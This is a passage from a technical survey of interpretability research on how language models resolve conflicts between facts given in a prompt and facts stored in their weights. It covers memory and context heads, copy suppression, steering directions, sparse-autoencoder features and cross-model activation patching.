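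Popularity made much less difference when the models read the false sentence without answering first. Four of the five then accepted it at least 94 percent of the time in every popularity third, and only Llama clearly resisted it more on popular questions. Instructions had a bigger effect. Telling a model to use only the document, rather than its own knowledge, raised the rate at which it gave the document's answer by 29 to 94 percentage points.

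Some of the false answers were also implausible, such as one naming an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A model could reject such an answer without strongly remembering the right one, so researchers should make false answers similarly plausible across the facts they compare.

Fouilhé and colleagues found more mixed evidence in 31 open models. They estimated a country's frequency in training data from how common its name is in ordinary text. Seventeen models relied noticeably more on memory for more common countries, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, possibly because these models saw so much text that they store even rare countries well. Across all six relations, larger models tended to rely more on memory (rank correlation 0.53). Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage increased reliance on the prompt in every model,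 by a median of 19 points.

These popularity results are broadly compatible. The effect is common but depends on the model and on how the researcher presents the conflict. *DYNAMICQA* adds little support because its two analyses give opposite signs. In Llama 2, popularity had a weak positive correlation of 0.10 with how far a passage shifted the model's answers, though Jeripity Venkata quotes this figure as −0.10. In a regression with several predictors, popularity had a coefficient of −0.05.

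The findings on changing facts are harder to reconcile. Marjanović and colleagues found that passages shifted Llama 2's answers less when a fact had more edits, with a correlation of −0.27. Edits were also the strongest predictor in their regression (−0.08), although the full set of predictors explained only 14 percent of the variation. Jeripity Venkata found no effect of edits (+0.02, p = 0.89), but most of those questions concerned stable facts such as a film's director, and the count included every edit to the subject's Wikidata entry rather than edits to the fact in question, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

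Dey and colleagues examined a more direct conflict, between results on DynamicQA and on MULAN, another dataset of changing facts. On MULAN, changing facts were easier to update: Llama 2 switched to a replacement answer for 72 percent of them and for 60 percent of facts with a single fixed answer. By the same measure on DynamicQA, three of four models switched less often for changing facts than for static ones. Falcon Instruct, for example, switched for 20 percent of changing facts and 53 percent of static ones. Using DynamicQA's measure on MULAN did not reverse MULAN's result, so the disagreement seems to come more from the choice of facts than from the measure.

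The gap between changing and fixed facts also varies with model size. On MULAN, Gemma 3 4B updated 47 percent of changing facts and 38 percent of fixed ones, but the rates differed by less than one percentage point in the 1B and 12B versions. Popularity and edit history are therefore not safe substitutes for measuring how strongly the model under study stores each answer.

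## Searching for attention heads that settle conflicts between prompt and memory

Most searches for a shared mechanism have studied conflicts between prompt and memory, which are the easiest to create. Researchers look for attention heads that favour one of the two answers, strengthen or remove those heads, and count how many answers change. A head that resolves conflicts in general should do so for facts about companies as well as capitals, and should still do so when the prompt is reworded.

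### Memory heads and in-context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) introduced prompts that state a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for that country's capital. Fouilhé and colleagues later reused these prompts. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. They calculated how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B directly added to the logits of "Warsaw" and "London". Some heads consistently favoured the same source across 200 sample prompts. From these, they picked a memory head (head 7 in layer 15), which favours the remembered capital, and an in-context head, which favours the city in the prompt.

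They then multiplied the vectors that a head copies by a constant. With a constant of −0.7 for the memory head, the share of prompts on which Pythia gave the false city rose from 26 to 86 percent, and the share on which it gave the true capital fell from 43 to 4 percent. The intervention worked as well for countries that appeared often in Pythia's training data as for rare ones. A constant of zero would have removed the head, but a negative constant reverses it, so that it suppresses the remembered capital. The experiment therefore shows that one head can override the model's memory, but not that the head normally decides between the answers.

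Getting the model to answer from memory was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of answers that gave the true capital only from 43 to about 50 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because MLP blocks also help store facts.

The researchers broke the memory head's weights down into their main directions and used the unembedding to see which words each direction promotes. Many of the words were geographical. They also tested the head, with the same constant, on CounterFact, a dataset of true and false statements about many subjects, using prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". The model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more invalid answers. The head seems to promote geographical facts rather than facts in general.

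### Removing heads

Jin and colleagues scored heads by path patching, in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt with a false capital and save the output of every head.
2. Replace the false capital with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the model again and save the outputs.
3. Repeat the original run with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except for the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

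A head's score is the resulting change in the gap between the two answers. Holding the other heads fixed stops them from distorting the score, but a head that resolves the conflict by weakening later heads that promote an answer could then score close to zero.

To make a model rely on either the prompt or its memory, Jin and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the heads that most favoured the other source. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of memory-based answers from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Removing memory heads raised the average share of prompt-based answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent.

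Jin and colleagues selected the heads using only capitals, then tested them on three other relations. In GPT-2 XL, the share of answers from memory rose from 42 to 74 percent for official languages, but only from 37 to 51 percent for countries and from 42 to 53 percent for continents. In Llama 2 7B, the share for continents rose from 31 to 91 percent. They concluded that the heads are universal, but the four relations are closely related, and heads specific to geography could produce the same result.

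The method transferred poorly to company headquarters when Li and colleagues applied it to Gemma. Removing heads selected using capitals raised accuracy on capitals from 15 to 64 percent when the prompt contained a false sentence, but raised accuracy on headquarters only from 1 to 22 percent. The limit is less clear in Llama 2, where accuracy on headquarters rose from 1 to 74 percent but reached only 12 percent when a longer passage supported the false answer.

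One of Jin and colleagues' experiments does suggest that something selects between answers. When a prompt gave both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6 percent of the time. Blocking attention to different parts of the prompt indicated that the model was copying this answer from the text instead of recalling it. The researchers inferred that the attention blocks contain a mechanism that distinguishes knowledge in the model's memory from knowledge in the prompt and selects between them. However, the true statement comes first in their template, so its position may have helped. Copying heads might also attend more strongly to a city that already fits the country, in which case the model wouldn't need a separate component to compare the two cities.

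### How suppressing the copied answer can favour the true one

Ortu and colleagues found attention heads that help the true answer without promoting it. They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, each on 10,000 prompts derived from CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small repeated the false answer for 96 percent of its prompts.

Several heads in GPT-2 small, including heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, strongly promote the copied answer, "Google". Two other heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10 (head 10 in layer 11), account for about 70 percent of the attention heads' total effect against that answer. Both attend mainly to "Google" and lower its logit, whereas Ortu and colleagues had expected them to read the true answer from the subject, "iPhone".

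*Competition of Mechanisms* links this behaviour to copy suppression, which *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes in detail. It works as follows:

1. Copying heads read "Google" in the first sentence and raise its logit at the end of the prompt. Other components raise the logit of "Apple".
2. "Google" becomes the leading prediction.
3. L10H7 and L11H10 respond to a predicted token that already appears in the text. They attend to its earlier occurrence and lower its logit.
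4. If "Google" was only slightly ahead, "Apple" now wins, even though its own logit has hardly changed.

Suppose "Google" has a score of 12 and "Apple" has a score of 11, and the two heads together subtract 2.2 from the score for "Google". "Apple" then has the higher score, 11 to 9.8. If "Google" had started at 15, its score would still be higher, 12.8 to 11.

When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, true answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. This removed about five-sixths of the true answers, but the drop was only 3.5 percentage points because the model usually copied anyway. Ablating only one of the heads could give a misleading result. *Copy Suppression* explains that without L10H7, the copied token stays a strong prediction, so L11H10 suppresses it more and partly makes up for the loss.

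Strengthening the heads had a much larger effect. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention from the end of the prompt to the false answer by five in both heads, which raised the share of true answers from 4 to 50 percent. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30 to 50 percent. But the researchers already knew which word was false and strengthened attention only to that word, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads can identify a false answer by themselves.

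Two groups at the University of Amsterdam, which share one author, re-examined these results in 2025 using the original code. Dotsinski and colleagues found that without the false sentence, GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so many of the prompts may have contained no real conflict. After they replaced the dataset with 6,098 properly filtered prompts, the main findings held, and strengthening the two heads, which they call "ablation", raised true answers from 5 to 46 percent. Campregher, Chen and colleagues also reproduced the effect in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. When they multiplied the attention of randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to ten, the model mostly kept copying.

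### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

The results so far fit two explanations. Under the selective explanation, the heads suppress answers that contradict the model's stored facts. This would make them close to resolvers, because they would have to compare the prompt with those facts. Under the general explanation, the heads suppress any copied answer, true or false, and favor the true answer only because the copied answer in these prompts is always false.

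Campregher and colleagues tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods by putting the true answer in the first sentence of the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If so, strengthening the heads should have made little difference, but true answers became steadily less common. When the researchers multiplied the attention by ten, both GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B gave the true answer less than 70 percent of the time. Pythia's wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" and "also".

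This supports the general reading, but the test has a weakness. A selective head might work by attending more to false statements than to true ones, and multiplying its attention by ten could override that difference. Comparing the unmodified heads on matching true and false statements would be a better test.

The wrong answers provide further evidence. If the heads' main effect is to block copying, strengthening them should reduce copied answers but may not make the model recall the true ones. Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened both heads on prompts that ended with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". Across 4,329 prompts, copied answers fell from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 small gave some other answer to the remaining 1,403 prompts.

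Some of the true answers may also have been copied from the prompt. Campregher and colleagues found that in 62 percent of GPT-2 small's prompts, the subject's name contains the true answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". When they multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by ten, the model gave the true answer for 71 percent of these prompts but for only 23 percent of the others. Apparently, when the false answer was blocked, the model often copied the true one from the subject's name instead. In Pythia 6.9B the difference was much smaller. Strengthening the heads raised true answers from about 30 to about 40 percent even when the name didn't contain the answer, so this model seems to recall more of the facts.

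### Model size, wording and subject

In Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that clearly promotes the copied answer. Support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Disabling the copying head raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent, and strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer was similarly ineffective. About half of each answer's logit appeared only in the last layer. The researchers could not tell whether Llama lacks specialised heads or their method missed them.

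Wording has large effects even in GPT-2 small. Without any intervention, the model gave true answers about half the time when prompts ended in a question, compared with 5 percent of the time with the original format. The two sets of prompts differ somewhat, but changing the format seems to raise the rate about as much as strengthening the two heads. The first word of the prompt matters less. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" lowered true answers to 2 percent, and replacing it with "Validate" raised them to 6 percent. With the heads strengthened, the rates were 31 percent for "Review" and 50 percent for "Validate".

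Campregher and colleagues varied the sentence structure. GPT-2 small gave the true answer for 412 of 10,000 prompts when both sentences followed the original pattern. When the first sentence instead had the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google.", the number rose to 2,186. When both sentences began with "Many people know", it fell to 10. Repeating a structure seems to encourage copying. Strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 increased true answers with every combination of structures, so the two heads kept their role even though their influence varied.

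The two heads' influence also depends on the prompt's topic. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted GPT-2 small's prompts by topic and strengthened both heads. True answers outnumbered copied ones only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecommunications. Many prompts about vehicles and computers contain the answer in the product's name, which could explain much of the difference.

In Pythia 6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found heads whose effect reverses depending on the prompt. Head 5 in layer 24 promotes the copied answer when the answer is a location, but the true answer when it is a language. Its average effect across all prompts is close to zero, so a search based on averages would treat it as unimportant.

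### Heads whose role depends on the prompt

Li and colleagues varied the form of the conflict by testing questions about capitals with no false statement, with one false sentence, and with a coherent passage supporting the false answer. They then removed one head at a time from Gemma. The table shows how each removal changed the probability of the prompt's answer, for the four heads whose removal raised it most in the single-sentence test.

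| Head removed | With one false sentence | With a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the heads, head 3 in layer 9 and head 5 in layer 13, worked against the prompt's answer when it appeared in a single sentence but supported it when it appeared in a passage, so neither is simply a memory head or a context head.

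When Li and colleagues removed whole attention or MLP blocks, the effect also depended on the prompt. Removing almost any block made the true answer less likely when the prompt contained no false statement, but more likely when it contained a false passage. This reversal is partly because the true answer's probability started at only about 0.03 with a false passage, so almost any damage to copying could raise it. The results for individual heads are more convincing, because the answer's probability moved in both directions.

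Li and colleagues call this mixture of roles the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. The layer 2 head in their two-layer model, for example, retrieves both the copied token and the stored fact, and the stronger signal determines the output. They prove that training a simplified version of this model on both tasks produces such a head by ordinary gradient descent. A head with two roles can therefore develop without any training on conflicts.

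### Running the model twice

Interventions that help individually can interfere with one another when combined, because a head's output depends on what earlier heads add to the residual stream. With a false passage in the prompt, removing the best single head raised the true answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14.

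Li and colleagues designed JUICE (Just Run Twice) to avoid this problem. It first tests every head on a small sample, usually four examples, that includes several kinds of conflict. It discards any head if intervening on it works against the desired source in even one kind of conflict, and keeps the heads with the strongest effects, typically five. The model then runs twice on each prompt. The first run saves the outputs of the chosen heads, and the second adds the saved outputs, multiplied by a scaling factor, to the same heads. The scaling factor can be negative, which subtracts the saved output.

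The two-layer model shows why the second run helps. Suppose the layer 2 head gives 90 percent of its attention to the token to be copied and 10 percent to the subject, and writes both answers with a strength of 5. Removing the layer 1 head would turn the layer 2 head into a pure recall head, but a single-run method also removes the layer 2 head because it favoured copying before the layer 1 head was removed.

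| Intervention | Stored fact | Copied token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Remove both heads in one run | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract both heads' saved outputs in a second run | 4.5 | −4.5 |

In the second run, subtracting the layer 1 head's saved output cancels its contribution. Assuming the layer 2 head now attends only to the subject, it contributes 5 to the stored fact and nothing to the copied token. Subtracting its saved output of 0.5 and 4.5 leaves the values in the last row.

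JUICE made Gemma follow its memory more reliably than the other methods did. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, across six relations.

| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| JUICE with a single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JUICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

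The heads were identified using only tests on capitals, yet JUICE also worked for relations unrelated to geography. When the prompt contained a false passage, JUICE raised Gemma's accuracy on company headquarters from 0 to 59 percent, close to its 64 percent with no conflict. JUICE can also make models follow the prompt. On five datasets where the prompt's answer was correct, it raised Gemma's average accuracy from 45 to 66 percent.

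This is the strongest evidence here that the same heads affect conflicts over different facts. But it does not show that those heads select between answers, because subtracting the output of heads that only carry the prompt's answer could produce the same pattern. The user also decides in advance whether the model should follow the prompt or its memory.

### Shared heads and a universal resolver

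A few heads recur across many facts, and some of them are also active when there is no conflict. For example, L10H0 in GPT-2 small promotes the copied answer in Ortu and colleagues' prompts. According to *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the same head passes the country's name to the end of the prompt when the model recalls a capital, and it is active in a variety of other tasks. Such a head moves information that the model needs for many purposes, which may not include resolving conflicts.

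L10H7 and L11H10 are better candidates, because they can decide the outcome by suppressing one answer. But they also suppress true statements, and they can only suppress an answer that appears in the text. They could not suppress either answer when GPT-2 completes the biography of Niels Cavalli, because neither "Ukopnwm" nor "Ohfgrgr" is in the prompt. A universal resolver would have to work in such cases too. Pham and colleagues later tried JUICE on conflicts of that kind.

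The effects of wording also make it hard to defend a fixed division between memory heads and context heads. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells between the false sentence and the question about capitals. Pythia 2.8B then gave the prompt's answer 93 percent of the time, up from 29 percent. With the same change, Ministral-3 Base 3B gave the prompt's answer less often, by 39 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues did not intervene on heads, so the cause is unknown.

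However, heads that change roles do not rule out a shared resolver. When head 3 in Gemma's layer 9 changes roles, its input must have changed. The longer passage may give it different text to attend to. Alternatively, an earlier component may signal whether to use the prompt or memory, perhaps along a single direction in the residual stream like the one Minder and colleagues propose.

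## Searching for one control signal that chooses between prompt and memory

Different facts could share a control signal in the residual stream instead of a set of heads. Earlier components would write the signal, and later heads would retrieve the prompt's answer or the remembered one depending on its value. The strongest published case for a shared mechanism comes from Minder and colleagues, who found one such signal in each of three models, a single direction that switches answers between prompt and memory across many relations.

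### Patching a one-dimensional subspace

In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream at each token position is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A direction is a vector *u* with the same number of entries and a length of one. Its multiples form a line, or one-dimensional subspace. The dot product *u* · *h* gives the position of a residual vector *h* along that line. The rest of *h* is perpendicular to the line.

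Subspace patching replaces only that number. If *h*ₛ comes from a source run and *h*ₜ from the run under test, the patched vector is

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + (u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_t)\,u$$

If *u* encodes only which source to use, the patched run keeps its own question and candidate answers but switches from one answer to the other.

To find *u*, Minder and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same false statement and the same question but opposite instructions about whether to use the statement. They froze the model's weights and adjusted *u* by gradient descent, so that the patched run became more likely to give the source run's answer. Once they had *u*, they no longer needed a source run. They could set the position along the line to a constant *k*:

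$$\tilde h = h + (k - u \cdot h)\,u$$

### Finding the direction in Llama 3.1

The search requires a model that reliably answers from the prompt or from memory as instructed. Minder and colleagues used questions covering 23 relations. Each question came with a paragraph supporting a false answer and an instruction either to use only the paragraph or to ignore it. They fine-tuned the attention weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 2,048 examples and measured its pair accuracy. A question counts as correct only if the model gives the paragraph's answer under one instruction and the remembered answer under the other, so a model that always copies from the paragraph scores zero. The fine-tuned model scored about 90 percent, and the original model scored about 88 percent with ten worked examples in the prompt.

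To locate the choice, Minder and colleagues patched attention outputs at the last token between runs with opposite instructions. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction, but when the switch was towards the paragraph, the paragraph's answer remained unlikely in the model's intermediate predictions until after layer 24. This suggests that layers 12 to 16 pass on which source to use and later layers retrieve the answer. Layer 24 mattered for both answers, and they hypothesise that it loads whichever one the earlier signal indicates. The division isn't exact, because they also found other sets of layers that could produce the same switches.

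They looked for *u* in the residual stream after layer 16. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the position along *u* to 6 to get the paragraph's answer or −6 to get the remembered one. Changing this one number in one layer reproduced most of the instruction's effect, with a pair accuracy of 83 percent, compared with 95 percent when the same model received written instructions.

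### How far the direction carries

The same direction also worked in models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. In the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steering gave a pair accuracy of 73 percent, well above the model's score with written instructions. In the base model, which has no instruction training, steering scored 0 percent on plain prompts but did better than in the fine-tuned model when the prompt included ten worked examples. The signal may exist in the base model but work only when examples show what the task is.

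Steering also worked on questions unlike those used to find the direction. It did about as well as written instructions, or better, on factual questions that need an extra step of reasoning and on arithmetic questions that contradict known facts. For example, a prompt might state that 5 = 9 and then ask for (5 + 1)/2, which is 3 using memory and 5 using the prompt. These results are hard to explain if the direction promotes particular facts or applies to only one relation.

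Minder and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3 and found an effective direction in each. The direction is specific to each model family, but a universal circuit only has to be shared across facts within one model. In all three families, the fine-tuned instruct model's direction also worked in the original instruct model and the base model.

This result goes further than the searches for memory heads and context heads because it covers more relations and a single intervention can make the model use either the prompt or its memory. Yu and colleagues could easily make Pythia copy from the prompt but struggled to make it recall from memory. Shih and colleagues found directions that transferred poorly between types of question, but they derived each direction from a single type. Training on 23 relations at once favours a direction that works for all of them, if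 one exists.

### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which often contains more than 100,000 features. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers hope that each stands for one recognisable property. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues used these features to control whether a model follows its prompt or its memory in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024).

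They first trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to detect whether a prompt's passage agreed with the model's memory or contradicted it. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from the first layer to the middle layers and then declined. A resolver that responds to conflicts would need this information, but a classifier can read information that the model never uses.

Their steering method, SpARE, has three steps:

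1. Sort conflicting prompts by whether the model gave the passage's answer or the remembered one, and record the features active at the last token.
2. Keep the features that are most informative about which answer the model gave, and note which answer each one favours.
3. To make the model use its memory, subtract the features that favour the passage and raise those that favour memory to their usual level in memory-based answers. To make it use the passage, do the reverse.

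In Gemma 2 9B, SpARE edits fewer than 0.05 percent of the features in six layers. Zhao and colleagues report that it outperformed other methods of editing activations by 10 percent and in-context examples by 7 percent. In Llama 3 8B they edited layers 13 to 16, nearly the same layers that Minder and colleagues identified in the closely related Llama 3.1. In Gemma they edited layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31, so the control in that model is not confined to one group of adjacent layers.

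Most of these features may be unnecessary. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B with one feature at a time and found that some single features worked better than SpARE's whole set for the same layer. The most effective feature in layer 30 ranked fairly low on how informative it was about the model's choice, so this measure is a poor guide to causal effect. Their method uses only eight features in Gemma and beat the best method that uses large feature sets by an average of 18 percent across three models.

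The eight features also worked better together than any one did alone, which is more consistent with a small group of signals spread over several layers than with a single signal. However, Zhang and colleagues set the steering strength as a multiple of each feature's largest known activation, so some of the effect may come from activations that ordinary prompts rarely produce.

### Entropy neurons

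The entropy neurons that Tighidet and colleagues ablated act at the end of the network. They write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero, so they barely change any logit directly. But they lengthen the residual vector, which makes the final normalisation scale down the vector's other components. This moves the logits closer together without changing their order.

Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's most likely token, so this mechanism alone could hardly change the answer. That may be why ablation rarely switched Phi-1.5 from the remembered answer to the one in the prompt.

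The evidence is also stronger in some models than in others. The researchers compared the share of answers that changed after ablating entropy neurons with the share that changed after ablating each of 100 random sets of neurons. Entropy neurons ranked at about the 99th percentile in Phi-1.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2, but only at the 91st in Mistral 7B and between the 92nd and 93rd in Pythia-1.4B.

### Does training build new machinery?

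If a model already contains a control signal, training it to rely on the prompt might only strengthen that signal. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested this by training nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained five with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers among those the model samples. They trained three on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and one on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO).

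The researchers then tested 1,089 facts that the original model knew, each paired with a prompt that contradicted it. When the original model gave one of the two answers, it chose the prompt's answer 55.8 percent of the time. The figure was 56 to 60 percent after reinforcement learning, 62.0 percent after fine-tuning on conflicts and 64.6 percent after DPO. On questions like those used for DPO, the increase was much larger, from 58.6 to 96.4 percent.

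To see whether the trained models used new heads, Gupta and Gupta removed each of the 336 heads in turn and listed the eight with the largest effect on conflicts. In each of the six versions they checked, seven or eight of these heads were also in the original model's top eight. None of the eight was among the most important heads for a matching recall task. Removing the conflict heads reversed the preferred answer in 84 percent of conflicts but in less than 1 percent of recall questions. Either a resolver or heads that only copy from the prompt would produce this pattern.

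They also estimated a direction in the original model by a simpler method than gradient descent. They took the difference between the average residual vector from conflicts in which the model followed the prompt and the average from conflicts in which it followed memory. The table shows how often each model gave the prompt's answer after they added or subtracted a multiple of this direction, with random directions of the same length for comparison.

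| Model | Intervention | This direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Added | 56.9% | 46.0% |
| Fine-tuned on conflicts | Subtracted | 26.7% | 67.2% |
| DPO | Subtracted | 42.5% | 70.1% |

At the largest dose that passed the researchers' checks for side effects, adding the direction to the original model recovered 35 percent of the gain from DPO. The direction stayed almost the same throughout DPO training, even though most of the improvement came in the first fifth of training.

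These results suggest that training mostly strengthened existing mechanisms. But subtracting the direction from the model fine-tuned on conflicts pushed it far below the original model's rate, so the intervention did more than undo the training. Most of DPO's gain also remains unexplained, and new computation could have developed along unmeasured directions. The original model had already gone through instruction training, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining alone produces the signal.

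### When a retrieval circuit forms

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) tracked small transformers from the start of training. Each of their artificial documents gives an item one value several times, then a new value once, and the model has to report the new value. The values change with every document, so the weights cannot store the answers and the conflict is within the prompt. The study therefore offers only indirect evidence about conflicts between prompt and memory.

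Many of the models began by copying whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end of the document. When the update could occur at three distances, this shortcut was right about a third of the time. The models then abruptly developed a circuit that finds earlier statements about the item in question. The circuit formed before step 1,000 of 16,000 when the old value appeared 16 times, but only near step 6,000 when the old value appeared three times. When the old value appeared twice, the circuit failed to form in four of five settings.

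All 75 models in the main experiment reached at least 99.9 percent accuracy, but they had not all learned the same rule. In every training document, the newest value was also the rarest, so a model could succeed by using either property. Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the two properties pointed to different values. In one setting, three training runs differed only in their random seed, and the edit moved the models towards the rarest value in 10, 48 and 98 percent of documents.

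The training data therefore determined when a circuit formed but not which rule it followed. If the same is true of conflicts between prompt and memory, two models with identical behaviour could resolve them through different mechanisms. Finding a control signal in one model would then be weak evidence about another, so it is valuable that Minder and colleagues found a direction in all three families.

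### Steering a choice and making one

Minder and colleagues selected their direction because patching it changes answers. It might still play no part in the choice when nobody intervenes. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, explained how such a search can produce an illusion. The direction it finds may be a mixture of two others:

- A **disconnected** direction varies with the property under study, but later layers do not respond to it.
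- A **dormant** direction can change the output, but ordinary prompts leave it constant.

Suppose a residual vector has just two coordinates. The disconnected one is 6 when the instruction is to use the prompt and −6 when it is to ignore it. The dormant one is always 0. If the search settles on a direction halfway between the two, *u* = (1, 1)/√2, patching from the first prompt into the second gives

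$$(-6,\,0) + \left(\tfrac{6}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{-6}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,\,6)$$

The dormant coordinate has moved from 0 to 6, which never happens on ordinary prompts. This change could flip the answer even if the model normally represents the instruction in some other way.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that researchers would intuitively accept as correct. They attributed the illusions reported in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Illusions are still mathematically possible, so each proposed direction needs further evidence.

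Minder and colleagues found that, across versions of Llama 3.1, pair accuracy correlated strongly (0.908) with how far apart the two instructions placed the model along *u*. However, the illusion would also produce such a separation. In the example, the two prompts sit at about 4.2 and −4.2 along *u*, entirely because of the disconnected coordinate.

The direction that Gupta and Gupta computed from averages is less vulnerable to this problem, because a dormant coordinate has the same average in both groups and cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. But the two groups contain different facts. The model may follow the prompt mainly on facts it remembers poorly, in which case the direction could partly encode how well the model remembers a fact rather than a choice between sources.

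Because Minder and colleagues used instructions, it is also unclear whether the model sets the signal by itself when it has none. The signal might instead stay at a neutral value, so that the outcome depends on the relative strength of the two answers. Steering without an instruction shows only that the signal can still take effect. The features in SpARE and the direction in Gupta and Gupta's audit are more relevant here because both come from conflicts grouped by the answer the model gave.

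Researchers could test this by measuring the position along *u* in conflicts without instructions and checking whether it predicts the answer among facts of similar strength. They could then fix the position at its average for all prompts. If the answers stayed the same, the model probably wasn't using the signal to choose between them.

### Two stored facts

Even a genuine switch between prompt and memory would not help a model choose between two universities that are both in its weights. Suppose the switch multiplies the logits of all remembered answers by a positive factor *g*, which is large when the model relies on memory and small when it relies on the prompt. If the two universities would otherwise have logits *m*₁ and *m*₂, the gap between them becomes

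$$y_1 - y_2 = g\,(m_1 - m_2)$$

The switch can widen or narrow the gap, but the university that was ahead stays ahead.

The same problem arises in searching for a new direction that chooses between stored facts. In a context–memory conflict, one candidate always appears in the prompt, so a single signal can favour that candidate for any fact. Niels Cavalli's two universities both come from biographies of the same form. A shared signal could choose between them only if the model also stored some general difference between the two versions, such as which one appeared more often or more recently in training. Otherwise, a direction that moves the model towards "Ukopnwm" would have to represent that university in particular, so it could not settle a conflict between two other universities.

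## Searching for a universal circuit when both facts are in the weights

Pham and colleagues searched most directly for a single mechanism that could settle conflicts between two stored facts, such as two different universities for Niels Cavalli. The January 2026 version of *Where Knowledge Collides* covered GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B and raised the question of a universal circuit without testing for one. A later revision added Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B and ran that test.

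They first found the layers where the two answers compete, then selected the heads that contribute most to each answer, and finally looked for heads that recur across conflicts.

### Where the answers compete

Pham and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and calculated the entropy of the resulting prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

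A prediction that puts all its probability on "Uk" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that splits it evenly between "Uk" and "Oh" has 1 bit. Entropy rises in the last few layers, which Pham and colleagues took as a sign that the conflict arises there. Entropy alone can't establish this, because it would also rise if the model spread its probability across all 25 universities.

Pham and colleagues therefore also measured how much each attention and MLP block changes the probability of the two stored answers, and compared this with the average change for the five most likely other tokens. In the last layers, attention blocks affected the stored answers differently from the other tokens. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, as they acknowledge, so this method could miss a conflict that begins earlier.

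### Cross-model activation patching

To find out which layers affect the answer, researchers need activations from a run in which no other answer competes with "Uk". Ordinary activation patching takes them from the same model's run on another person, such as someone whose only university is Ukopnwm. SynWikiBio, the dataset of invented biographies, contains many such people. With real facts, it is rarely possible to find a second question that has the same answer and no conflict. Patching also transfers some information about the other person's name, birth date and birthplace, because these differ between the two prompts.

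Cross-model activation patching (CMAP) copies activations from one model into another while giving both the same prompt. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to find out why training on arithmetic made Llama-7B better at tracking which object is in which box. Accuracy was 66 percent in the original model and 82 percent in the trained ones. When the researchers copied the outputs of one group of attention heads from a trained model into the original, the original performed as well as the trained model.

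Pham and colleagues adapted the method to conflicts as follows:

1. Run the clean model, which has seen only the Ukopnwm biography, on Cavalli's prompt and save the output of the chosen component.
2. Run the mixed model, which has seen both biographies, on the same prompt and replace that component's output with the saved one.
3. Count a success if the mixed model's answer changes from "Oh" to "Uk".

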